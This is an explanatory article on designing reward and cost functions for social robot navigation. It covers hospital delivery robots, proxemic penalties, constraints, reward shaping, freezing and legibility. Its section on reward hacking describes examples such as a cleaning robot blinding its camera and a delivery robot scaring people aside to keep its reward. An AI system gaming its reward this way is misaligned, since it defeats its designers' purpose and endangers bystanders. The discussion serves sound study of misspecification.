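# Reward functions for robots that work around people: safety, predictability and social bias

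## What a robot's reward function does and why people make it hard to write

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action a robot can take in each situation. Engineers train or program the robot to make the sum of those numbers over time as large as possible. Some use a cost function instead, which reverses the sign, so the robot keeps the sum small. For a robot in a fenced factory cell, the rule can be short, covering only whether the part went into the right slot and how many seconds it took. Robots now also carry medicine through hospitals and meals along city pavements, where the rule must also cover how they affect the people they meet.

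Hospital deliveries make a good running example because they are ordinary. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, describe robots that take infusion bags from the pharmacy to the wards at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Staff load the boxes and pick a ward on a screen. The robot drives there at 2.0 m/s, riding the lifts and passing through the doors by itself. It shares the corridor between the pharmacy and the ward with nurses, visitors and patients.

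### The vocabulary, in one corridor

The *state* is everything about the current moment that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, which way it faces, where the ward is, where the people are and how they are moving. An *action* is a command such as "0.8 m/s, turn slightly left", which the robot carries out for a fraction of a second before the next one. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, which is usually less than the whole state. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, trained a robot in simulated crowds, giving it the relative position of each pedestrian but no information about their speed or whether they would react to it.

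The robot receives a *reward* after each action. Shen and colleagues' full rule for setting it fits in a small table. The first of the top four lines that applies sets the main reward for the step, and the value from the last line is added to it.

| What happens in the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot comes within 0.3 m of its goal | +10 |
| The robot touches a person | −20 |
| The gap to the nearest person is d metres, with d below 0.25 | 10 × (d − 0.25) |
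| Anything else | 4 × the metres gained towards the goal |
| Every step, in addition | −0.025 |

The *return* is the sum of rewards over the trip, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, γ, does the shrinking:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, ten points for arriving 50 steps from now are worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05 now, while ten points for arriving 150 steps from now are worth 2.21. Discounting therefore favours faster arrival even without a time penalty.

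*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on this score. The robot starts by moving more or less at random, and over many simulated trips an algorithm shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. The designers supply the table but no instructions for tasks such as getting round a medicine trolley, and anything they leave out of the table doesn't affect what the robot learns.

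### Where the score sits in a real robot

Shen and colleagues use the reward as a training signal. It shapes the policy in simulation, and the deployed robot runs only the finished policy. If a hospital decides that 25 cm is too close, somebody has to edit the reward table and train the policy again.

A motion planner, by contrast, computes its score while driving. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) ran robots on a score with three weighted penalties: the squared distance to the destination, intrusions into people's personal space, and trespass over the edge of the work area. The controller samples 2,000 candidate motions, predicts where people will be over nearly five seconds, scores the candidates and steers towards those with low penalties. It repeats this many times a second, so changing a weight changes the driving at once. The predictive controller in Nav2, a widely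 used open-source navigation package, has the same structure. Its scoring terms are called "critics", and users can tune or replace them.

The newest use of reward functions is to refine large pretrained models. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) started with a network, trained largely by imitating people, that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It then refined the network with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice on the physical robot, the network succeeded in all 30 trials of every task, including putting a flower into a wine bottle. A similar method from the company Physical Intelligence, *RL Token* (2026), made robots up to three times faster on the hardest part of jobs such as driving screws. These results are impressive, and a reward of 1 for completion is very simple, but it contains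 no term for a person standing beside the arm.

Many robots at work today have no reward in the learning sense. The Qingdao machines follow preprogrammed routes. An earlier hospital robot, described in *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot*, keeps to a lane, and when it catches up with a slow walker it stops, waits and moves on. Other robots copy recorded driving without any score. Hand-built systems also remain hard to beat on reliability. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested a warehouse robot with a policy trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. It reached its goal in 91.7 per cent of real trials, 8.3 points below the maker's conventional production system. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) meant to include reinforcement learning in their physical tests of navigation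 among people, but left it out because most of the policies they tried failed outside simulation. Hand-built planners present the same difficulty as reward functions, though, because somebody still has to choose their cost terms and weights.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a nurse is standing at a trolley in the corridor, leaving a gap. The robot can squeeze through in two steps with 20 cm to spare, or wait 100 steps until the nurse has finished. In this example, the rewards are those in the table, the robot covers 0.1 m per step, and there is no discounting.

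Squeezing through incurs a discomfort penalty of 10 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.5 in each of the two steps, or −1.0 in total. The robot also loses 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 in progress reward, because the table gives either the discomfort penalty or the progress reward in a step, never both. The total loss is 1.8. Waiting 100 steps loses 100 × 0.025 = 2.5, which is 0.7 more, so a well-trained robot will brush past the nurse. The two options break even at 72 steps of waiting, and discounting would lower that number because waiting also delays the ten points for arrival.

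A *penalty* lowers the robot's total reward, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. This is true even of the collision term, which on this scale subtracts as much as 800 steps of delay. Designers can make a penalty much larger, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it. The corridor planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), for example, has a weight of 1,000 on distance to the goal, 5,000 on straying from the path and 1,000,000 on closeness to people.

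A *constraint* is a limit that the robot must not break, however much reward it would gain by doing so. If "never drive within 25 cm of a person" is a constraint, the robot can't squeeze past the person and has to wait, whether that takes 100 steps or 1,000.

A penalty cannot always replace a limit, even if its weight is chosen carefully. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which is about deep learning in general, gives a simple example. The task is to find the angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. For every weight c below 1, the best angle is 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. For every weight above 1, it is 0 degrees, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is at its largest.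 No weight yields 30 degrees. Similarly, a designer who increases the penalty for discomfort may find that a robot barges past people at one setting and refuses to pass anybody at the next.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints help with accountability. An inspector can check a limit of 25 cm, but a penalty weight of 10 doesn't specify a level to check, and lowering it to 8 looks like routine tuning. They still accept penalties for soft preferences. For the delivery robot, that suggests a limit on contact and a penalty for mere closeness. The limit needs careful wording, because a nurse who walks up to a parked robot brings the gap below 25 cm whatever the robot does.

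### What people add to the problem

The third line of the table stands for discomfort, but it contains only a distance because no sensor on the robot can measure discomfort. Stratton and colleagues had 74 participants in the USA and France share a small room with a moving robot, and measured their discomfort with questionnaires after each trial. Questionnaires come too late for a reward function, which needs a number at every step, so designers use a substitute. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys over 100 works on navigation by deep reinforcement learning, all of which penalise collisions, reward arrival and penalise coming closer to a person than a set distance.

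The usual source for such distances is *proxemics*, the study of the space people keep from one another. Edward Hall, the anthropologist who founded it, divided that space into four zones. In the figures that Trepella and colleagues use, the intimate zone reaches to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m, with the public zone beyond. The 25 cm in the table looks rather permissive by comparison, because a robot can pass at 30 cm, well inside the intimate zone, without losing any reward. But a stricter rule could stop the robot from passing people in corridors. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a person half a metre across who stands in the middle leaves 95 cm on each side. A robot 60 cm wide that keeps against the wall still passes at 35 cm, so if it had to stay out of the intimate zone, it would have to wait to deliver its infusions. Hall's zones also describe distances between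 people. People may want a different distance from a loaded cart, and that probably depends on the cart. Stratton and colleagues used one robot of 24.5 kg and another of 226.8 kg because they expected size and mass to matter.

Distance can be measured, but most *social norms*, the shared and often unwritten expectations about conduct, are harder to put into numbers. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) gives two examples of violations, cutting a queue and driving between two people who are talking, and assumes that a function scoring such offences exists. People easily recognise a queue, but it is hard to write down when three people near a lift are one. Byrd (2022), writing about stock trading in *Learning Not to Spoof*, describes this kind of conduct as having examples "but no programmable definition".

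Norms also differ between wards of the same hospital, so a reward function tuned on one ward can be wrong for another. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital delivery robot. Staff on the acute internal medicine ward hardly tolerated the robot because it interrupted their work, but it was received differently in the obstetrics unit.

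Part of what looks like a robot's skill may be other people getting out of its way. Shen and colleagues varied the average probability that a simulated pedestrian would respond to a robot in view. With 20 pedestrians, a standard geometric method that relies on both parties to dodge collided in 3 per cent of trips when that probability was 0.7, and in 22 per cent when it was 0.3. Their own policy, trained with less and less cooperative crowds, went from 1 to 6 per cent. The pedestrians were simulated, but the direction of the effect is plausible. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded areas, found that people consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. Such trips would score as excellent in the table, because none of its lines counts a pedestrian stepping aside.

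Most of the people who step aside for the robot are not its users. The pharmacist and the ward nurse work with it by their own choice or their employer's, but a visitor on the way to a bedside made no such choice. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that even incidental encounters with a robot change how non-users behave. In a church, *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) recorded tourists leaning against the plinth of a robot's microphone to photograph the building. They had no interest in the robot, which was in their way. Operators seldom collect data on these effects. Xu and colleagues found that delivery of the same load fell from 103 minutes to 70, but their four measures (labelling time, delivery time, errors and staffing) would not show whether a visitor had been pressed against the corridor wall.

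### Misspecification and reward hacking

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward function scores and what its designers, or the people it affects, want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who sort these mismatches into three types. The corridor example includes all three. The squeeze past the nurse is misweighting, where the reward function has the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Scoring distance instead of comfort is an ontological error, where the reward function uses a stand-in for what matters. A score that covers only the people within sensor range, and ignores the queue the robot has caused at the lift, has the wrong scope.

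*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the reward's purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its camera. A delivery robot might learn that driving quickly at people makes them jump aside, which keeps every gap above 25 cm and lets the robot keep earning its progress reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the score, which call for a new score, from flaws in the training environment, such as a simulator bug that lets the robot pass through a wall, but describes the border between them as fuzzy.

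A robot can behave badly because its reward is wrong or because training failed to find the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows both cases with a simulated agent on a grid with pits in it. When the reward for falling into a pit was +20, the best possible policy was to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. At +5 the agent also headed for the pit, but a better policy existed and training had failed to find it. The +20 case needs a different reward, while the +5 case needs more or better training.

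A robot's success rate can improve even when its reward is flawed, so that rate alone can hide the flaw. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned model that scored its attempts from camera images. On the physical arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent of trials, but the share in which it opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

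### Four aims

Kabir and Mysorewala reproduce a list of eight principles that the corridor score could serve, from safety and comfort to politeness and contextual appropriateness. Four aims cover most of what people stand to lose. *Physical safety* means that the robot does not hit or crush anyone. *Perceived safety* means that people feel safe near it, which is close to what Kabir and Mysorewala call comfort. *Predictability* means that the robot moves as an observer who knows its goal would expect. *Fair treatment*, which is not among the eight principles, means that the robot does not systematically serve some groups of people worse than others without a good reason.

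A robot can be safe, comfortable to be around or predictable without being all three. A cart that always stops 5 cm from a patient's shins never hits anyone, but it frightens patients. One that swings wide to stay out of everyone's personal zone may seem considerate to each person it avoids but erratic to the porter behind it. Trepella and colleagues ran eight hand-built controllers through 320 physical trials and had participants rate them. The trade-offs between efficiency, safety and comfort varied by scenario.

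Even stopping, the usual fallback, can be the wrong move. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a hospital corridor in which stretchers fill the usable width and travel at 3.0 m/s, while the robot's top speed is 2.85 m/s. If the robot stops, it blocks the stretchers, and if it retreats along the corridor, they catch up. It has to enter a side room, which clears the way for the stretchers but would surprise anyone standing behind the door.

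A rule that is the same for everyone can be unfair. Suppose a robot waits five seconds for a person to clear a narrow stretch and then edges forward. Most people need three seconds and never notice the rule. Someone with a walking frame needs twelve, so the robot closes in on them for the last seven seconds every time.

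## Hand-written rewards for moving among people

A designer picks both the five-second wait and the 25 cm line by hand. *Social navigation* means moving to a destination among people without harming, disturbing or confusing them. Most rewards for it consist of hand-picked numbers like these, and their terms come from a small set. Two rewards with the same terms but different weights can produce robots that behave very differently.

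### The stock of terms

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a robot to steer from raw laser scans with a reward that contains most of the standard terms. The robot receives a reward every quarter of a second. The first of the top five lines that applies sets the main reward, and the values from the last two lines are added to it.

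| What happens in the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot touches a person | −0.5 |
| The robot touches an obstacle | −0.05 |
| The gap to the nearest person is d metres, with d below 0.2 | −(0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |
| Every step, in addition | 0.03 × progress towards the goal |
| Every step, in addition | −0.0075 × a penalty for fast turning |

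The progress term gives the robot feedback from the start of training. Without it, a robot that starts out moving at random may need a great many trips before it happens to reach the goal. The designer has to penalize movement away from the goal as well as reward movement toward it, because otherwise the robot can earn points by moving back and forth.

The goal, collision and discomfort terms come from work by Chen and colleagues in 2017, and their values have hardly changed since. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still uses +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a discomfort distance of 20 cm.

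Other designs add penalties to this core. In their survey, Kabir and Mysorewala list collision penalties that depend on what the robot hits, as well as penalties for exceeding a time limit, moving against the flow of pedestrians, or cutting into a group. Some designs replace the circle around a person with a zone whose shape depends on what the person is doing or attending to. Kabir and Mysorewala warn that overly strict zones can make a robot inefficient and that time penalties work poorly in dense crowds.

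The scoring in the table depends only on the nearest person, so a robot that squeezes between two people at 10 cm from each loses no more than one that passes a single person at 10 cm. The reward in *SINRL* (Flögel et al., 2025) adds up a score from every person within a set radius. Each score falls as the difference between the person's velocity and the robot's grows, and falls further if the robot enters that person's personal space. A robot therefore loses little when it moves along with a crowd, but loses points at every step if it stops in a stream of walkers. The radius of personal space can vary from person to person, and some designs widen it for pedestrians who move erratically.

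Smoothness terms also differ. Van Der Meer and colleagues penalise all turning, even in a steady curve. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, penalise changes in the rate of turning, which targets wobbling. Their penalty is large. Going from straight ahead to the robot's fastest turn in one step incurs a penalty of 0.5, the same as 25 steps of delay.

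### What the weights imply

Under the rewards in the table, a robot that stays 10 cm from a person loses (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 per step. After one second, or four steps, it has lost 0.05, which equals the penalty for hitting an obstacle. After ten seconds it has lost 0.5, the penalty for hitting a person.

As with the nurse at the trolley, a robot can get more reward by brushing past someone. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward favors a robot close to its goal spending a second 10 cm from a person if that saves it a second and a half.

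The penalties in the table protect people less than their ten-to-one ratio between hitting a person and hitting a wall suggests. In most of these simulations a collision ends the trip, so the robot also loses the reward it still expected. If that was 0.8, the total loss is 1.3 for hitting a person and 0.85 for hitting a wall, a ratio of about one and a half. In cluttered test scenes, the three versions of the robot that Van Der Meer and colleagues trained hit people in at most 0.3 per cent of trips and obstacles in 1.7 to 2.2 per cent. This fits the weights, but the simulated people could also see the robot in these tests and step aside. In training they could not see it, so the robot had to do all the avoiding.

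Small differences in a formula matter as much as the main numbers. One common version of the discomfort line leaves out the factor of 0.25 for the length of the time step and sets the collision penalty at 0.25. The penalty for a time step at 10 cm is then 0.05, so five such steps add up to the same penalty as a collision, compared with 40 in the table above.

### Counting the closing speed

The discomfort line treats a porter one metre away the same whether he is walking away from the robot or straight at it, though only in the second case might he cause trouble. *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each person with a penalty field that stretches in the direction the person is moving relative to the robot.

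When neither the robot nor the person moves, the field extends to a gap of 20 cm, as in the standard reward. If each has a radius of half a metre and they approach head-on at 1.5 m/s each, the formula gives a penalty from a gap of about 3.2 m. From 2.5 m inwards, the penalty is 0.24 per step, almost the 0.25 for a collision. Maddumage and colleagues chose 2.5 m to match the distance that two walkers need to react and stop.

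The field also narrows as the relative speed rises. At the same 3 m/s, the robot can pass with 5 cm between its side and the person's shoulder without a penalty. This reward is therefore strict about collision courses but more lenient than the old one about fast, close passes.

Maddumage and colleagues trained four earlier navigation methods with each reward among five simulated people, then tested them in 500 cases per crowd size, with up to 20 people. For a method called SARL, the choice of reward made no real difference among five people (98 against 99 per cent of trips succeeded), but among 20 the new reward raised success from 44 to 59 per cent. Success fell from 34 to 25 per cent for SOADRL, which has a separate input channel for static obstacles. Maddumage and colleagues suspect that training in open space left that channel untrained. Further training among obstacles raised SOADRL's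 success with the new reward to 37 per cent in the densest crowd, still below the 40 per cent it reached with the old one.

### Rewarding the change in crowding

Another weakness of the discomfort line is that it gives the robot no information beyond 20 cm. A robot at 21 cm gets the same reward as one across the room, so it learns about personal space only by intruding on it. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) replaces the line with a smooth penalty based on Hall's four zones, built in stages.

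Each person gets a field that depends only on the distance d from that person. It is the sum of four bell curves, one per zone:

φ(d) = sum over the zones of A × exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

| Zone | Centre μ | Spread σ | Weight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

The field comes to 0.62 at the person's own position, 0.42 at 45 cm, 0.22 at one metre and 0.05 at 2.6 m.

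The fields of everyone in view then combine into a cost map. The cost at each point is 1 − exp(−S), where S is the sum of the fields there, so it stays below 1 in any crowd. This gives groups rough protection without any rule for recognising them. If two people stand 1.2 m apart, the point midway between them has a cost of 0.54, which is more than the 0.46 at the position of somebody standing alone. However, the map gives two strangers waiting for a lift the same protection as two people in conversation.

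The next stage reduces the map to a single number, C, by taking a weighted average over all points within 5 m of the robot. The weight falls slowly with distance, so a point 1.5 m away has 90 per cent of the weight of a point under the robot, and a point 5 m away has 32 per cent. With these settings, C is about 0.06 when a lone person is half a metre away and about 0.055 when that person is 1.5 m away. C therefore reflects how crowded the surroundings are more than how near the closest person is.

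Finally, the reward depends on how C changes from one step to the next:

reward = −λ × (C now − C one step ago), with λ = 15

The robot also earns one point per metre of progress. In the last step of a trip, a reward of +10 for reaching the goal or −10 for a collision replaces both terms.

### Why a close pass can cost nothing

Suppose the robot drives into a knot of people and C rises from 0.20 to 0.30. It loses 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 points. When it comes out on the other side, C falls back to 0.20 and the robot gets its 1.5 points back. This holds for any route. Over n steps the rewards add up to

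−λ × [(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁)] = λ × (C₀ − Cₙ)

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes*, leaving only the first and last values. Without discounting, a close pass on the way to the goal therefore adds no net penalty.

Discounting leaves a small penalty, because the reward subtracts λC at one step and adds it back at the next, when it counts for only 0.99 × λC (with γ = 0.99). With λ = 15, the difference is 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 per unit of C per step. A robot that spends ten steps in the knot at C = 0.30, rather than outside it at C = 0.20, therefore loses at most 10 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.15 points, which it makes up with 15 cm of progress.

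This cancelling is well known, and in other settings designers want it. *Reward shaping* means adding extra terms to guide learning, and it can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for heading towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops and collect the bonus over and over. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra terms are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following whenever the robot moves from s to s′:

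γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potential Φ the designer picks, the policies that were best before are still the best. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the discounted sum of the potential-based terms is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Single steps of a loop may still earn points, but no policy can raise its total from these terms by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy score highest in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

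If the potential is −λC, the proxemic reward of Soualhi and colleagues equals the theorem's safe term minus 0.15 × C. The safe term, which cannot change which policy is best, makes up nearly all of the reward, but robots trained with this reward still behaved differently.

### What explains the measured gains

Soualhi and colleagues trained robots in simulated crowds of 15 people who avoid collisions by a geometric rule. They used two existing neural networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and four versions of the reward that differ only in the social term. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and tested every trained policy on the same 100 episodes. The distance-based version comes from Nishimura and Yonetani's *L2B* (2020). The corridor results, averaged over the three runs, were as follows.

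| Social term | AttnGraph: collisions | AttnGraph: closest approach | MultiSoc: collisions | MultiSoc: closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.16 m | 38% | 0.19 m |
| Distance-based | 31% | 0.34 m | 33% | 0.35 m |
| Relative velocity | 37% | 0.35 m | 19% | 0.61 m |
| Proxemic | 23% | 0.67 m | 20% | 0.71 m |

With AttnGraph, the proxemic reward quadrupled the robot's average closest distance to people, but collisions fell by only four percentage points, and the collision rate varied by about two points between training runs in both conditions. The distance average covers only successful trips, so it leaves out the 23 per cent in which the robot hit somebody. In a second scene, where people cross a circle, collisions fell by one point with either network. The reward therefore kept robots farther from people on successful trips but did little to reduce collisions, except with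 MultiSoc in the corridor. No human took part, so whether the extra half metre would feel better to people is untested.

The remainder of 0.15 × C per step may explain some of the gains. It is small at each step, but over an episode of 100 steps, a route at C = 0.30 loses about one point more than a route at C = 0.20, which is a tenth of the reward for arriving. Because C measures crowding over several metres, the remainder favours going round the crowd. Soualhi and colleagues report that the robots took wider arcs at the edge of the crowd, and the average corridor trip with AttnGraph grew from 15.4 to 16.2 m.

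The last step of the trip may also matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero where a trip ends, since no later step can cancel it. In the proxemic reward, the final step contains only the +10 or −10, so the last penalty remains. A robot loses 4.5 points before discounting if its trip ends at C = 0.30, and 3 if it ends at C = 0.20. Collisions happen next to people, so this works like a somewhat larger collision penalty. It also reduces the total reward for reaching a goal in a crowded spot.

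Or the reward may simply have helped the robot learn. The theorem is about the best possible policy, and a robot that hits somebody in 27 per cent of its trips is unlikely to have found it. Without a social term, the robot gets no feedback about people until it touches one. The training algorithm also evaluates an action mainly by the rewards of about the next 17 steps, and uses a learned estimate for the rest. While that estimate is poor, the penalty for approaching people affects training more than the later reward that offsets it.

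Soualhi and colleagues varied λ and found that larger values gave more clearance, but at high values fewer trips succeeded. If the term were pure shaping, λ wouldn't affect the best policy, whereas the remainder and the uncancelled last penalty both grow with λ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested true potential-based terms on a humanoid robot and found that changing their weights did much less harm than with ordinary shaping, and that learning was only marginally faster. Both findings point towards the remainder and the last penalty, but not firmly, because a very large shaping term can also disrupt training. A training run with the missing γ put in and the last penalty cancelled would settle the question, but Soualhi and colleagues don't report one.

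In the same corridor, the relative-velocity reward had different effects with the two networks. With MultiSoc, it halved collisions but barely changed the share of time spent within 25 cm of a person, which fell from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent, as one would expect from a reward that does not account for fast, close passes. With AttnGraph, collisions rose by ten points, while time within 25 cm fell from 6.4 to 2.6 per cent. Only the network differed, so a ranking of rewards from one network may not carry over to another.

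### Yielding, and whose fault a collision is

All the rewards so far penalize the robot for a collision no matter who caused it. But a nurse reading a chart can walk into a robot that is standing still. Vaglio and colleagues divide collisions by fault. A collision is *active* if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person it touches is within a 90-degree sector extending 1.5 m in front of it. Any other contact with a person is *passive*. The penalty is 50 points for an active collision, 3.5 for a passive one, 30 for hitting an obstacle and 9 for running out of time.

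They also reward the robot for giving way. When somebody is in the sector, an urgency u rises from 0 at the sector's outer edge towards 1 as the person gets closer. A stopped robot earns 0.1 × u per step, and a moving one loses 0.1 × u × v, where v is its speed in metres per second. With a person 75 cm ahead, u is 0.5, so waiting earns 0.05 per step and driving at 1 m/s loses 0.05.

Every step also subtracts 0.02, which leaves the waiting robot with a net reward of 0.03 per step. A robot that parks in front of someone who isn't moving could therefore collect 15 points over the 500 steps of an episode and lose only 9 for running out of time. The reward for reaching the goal has to be large enough to make the robot move on. It seems to have been large enough in the tests, since the best policy ran out of time in only 0.7 per cent of trips.

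The definition of fault is rather lenient. A robot that clips somebody's heel at 50 degrees off its heading loses 3.5 points even at full speed, because the person was outside the sector. Vaglio and colleagues reason that the robot could not be expected to anticipate people coming from the side or from behind. That is fair when the person approaches the robot, but the rule also applies when the robot approaches the person.

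The effect of the yielding term is hard to judge because Vaglio and colleagues did not train a robot without it. When they trained the same network on the same reward with three different learning algorithms, the resulting robots stood still 32, 15 and 5 per cent of the time with somebody in the sector. The simulation had an even larger effect. The best robot learned among simulated people with two moving legs, which is what a laser scanner at ankle height detects. When it was retrained among people simulated as plain discs, yielding fell from 32 to 3 per cent, and collisions that were the robot's fault, including those with obstacles, rose from 3.3 to 24.5 per cent. Vaglio and colleagues also ran the best policy on a physical robot among five or six walking people. They describe the trials as successful but give no rates.

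### The robot that freezes

A classical planner had the highest score for yielding in those tests, 64.5 per cent, but it also ran out of time in 20.1 per cent of trips. Vaglio and colleagues conclude that part of this apparent courtesy was the robot getting stuck. Trautman and Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* identifies it as the typical reason robots time out in crowd tests.

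Van Der Meer and colleagues tested a planner that estimates the risk of hitting someone. Its predictions of where people would be became less certain the further ahead they went, until every path it considered had a high probability of collision. The planner stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 93.5 per cent of the time, the highest figure of any method tested, but timed out in 18.5 per cent of trips. In a second set of scenes with more open space, it timed out in only 3.3 per cent.

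A learned policy can freeze for a simpler reason, which is in the weights. Suppose a crowd blocks the way and the robot can either push through, with probability p of hitting someone, or stand still until time runs out. Let G be the reward for the goal and K the penalty for a collision, and ignore discounting and the smaller terms. Pushing through is the better choice when

(1 − p) × G − p × K > 0, which means p < G / (G + K)

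With the older values of 1 and 0.25, the robot should go ahead at any risk below 80 per cent. The threshold is 67 per cent for the table of Van Der Meer and colleagues, 50 per cent for that of Soualhi and colleagues, and 33 per cent for the hospital corridor's +10 and −20. In practice the robot can usually wait for a gap, which is better than both options. Even so, no hospital would accept any of these figures as the risk a robot may take when it stops waiting.

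To lower the collision risk the robot will accept to 1 per cent, the designer has to make the collision penalty 99 times the goal reward. The robot then stays put in any crowd where it can't get the risk below 1 per cent. It may not even learn to drive, because early in training it hits people far more often than that, and it first learns that standing still brings a higher reward than moving.

A penalty T for running out of time gets the robot moving again, but only by raising the threshold of acceptable risk to (G + T) / (G + K). Adding a time-out penalty of 0.2 to the rewards in Van Der Meer and colleagues' table would raise that threshold from 67 to 80 per cent.

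Designers mostly look for workable intermediate weights by trial and error. Vaglio and colleagues chose theirs in preliminary training runs so that no term would dominate the others. When Soualhi and colleagues raised λ too far, the robot began to avoid gaps that were narrow but passable. The best setting probably also depends on how full the corridor is, and a fixed weight can't adjust to that. Soualhi and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee a key limitation of their method and propose training under constraints as the next step.

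A robot can also ask for room. Qiu and colleagues trained robots to negotiate a passage, for instance by beeping. The *L2B* reward penalises a robot both for merely dodging people and for clearing its path too often. The hospital corridor's table had no penalty for making people step aside. On a ward at night, the reward would also need to penalise the beep.

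## Making the robot's motion predictable

People can tell from a beep that a robot is trying to get through, but not which side of them it will take. They have to work that out from how it moves, so some designers score how easily people can predict the robot's path and include the score in the reward.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. *Predictable motion* is what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect. *Legible motion* lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early. A nurse who has sent for a delivery knows where the robot is going and benefits from predictable motion, while a visitor who meets it outside the lift needs legible motion.

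In ambiguous scenes, moving the way people expect conflicts with revealing the goal early. If a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect it to move in a straight line, but for much of the way it could be heading for either bottle. An arm that bends away from the other bottle shows sooner which one it is reaching for, but it will look odd to anyone who already knew the goal.

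### A model of the person watching

To turn these definitions into numbers, the robot needs a model of what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently, keeping some cost C, such as the length of the path, low. The most predictable path to a known goal is then the one with the lowest cost, and a path's predictability score is exp(−C).

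An observer who does not know the goal has to work backwards from the path. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start, S, to G. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A goal becomes unlikely if going there by way of Q costs much more than going there directly.

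The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole path, with a weight f(t) that makes early moments count for more:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for f(t) is the time left in the trip.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot leaves a lift and crosses a lobby to one of two doors. The doors are 4 m ahead, one on each side of the centre line and 1 m from it. The robot is going to the right-hand door, but the observer doesn't know this at first and has no reason to expect one door over the other.

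Let C be half the squared speed, added up over a trip that lasts one unit of time. A straight drive that takes one unit of time then costs half the squared distance, which can serve as V_G. The doors are equally far from the lift, so the V_G(S) terms cancel, as does the cost of the path so far. What remains depends only on x, the number of metres the robot is to the right of the centre line:

P(right-hand door) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

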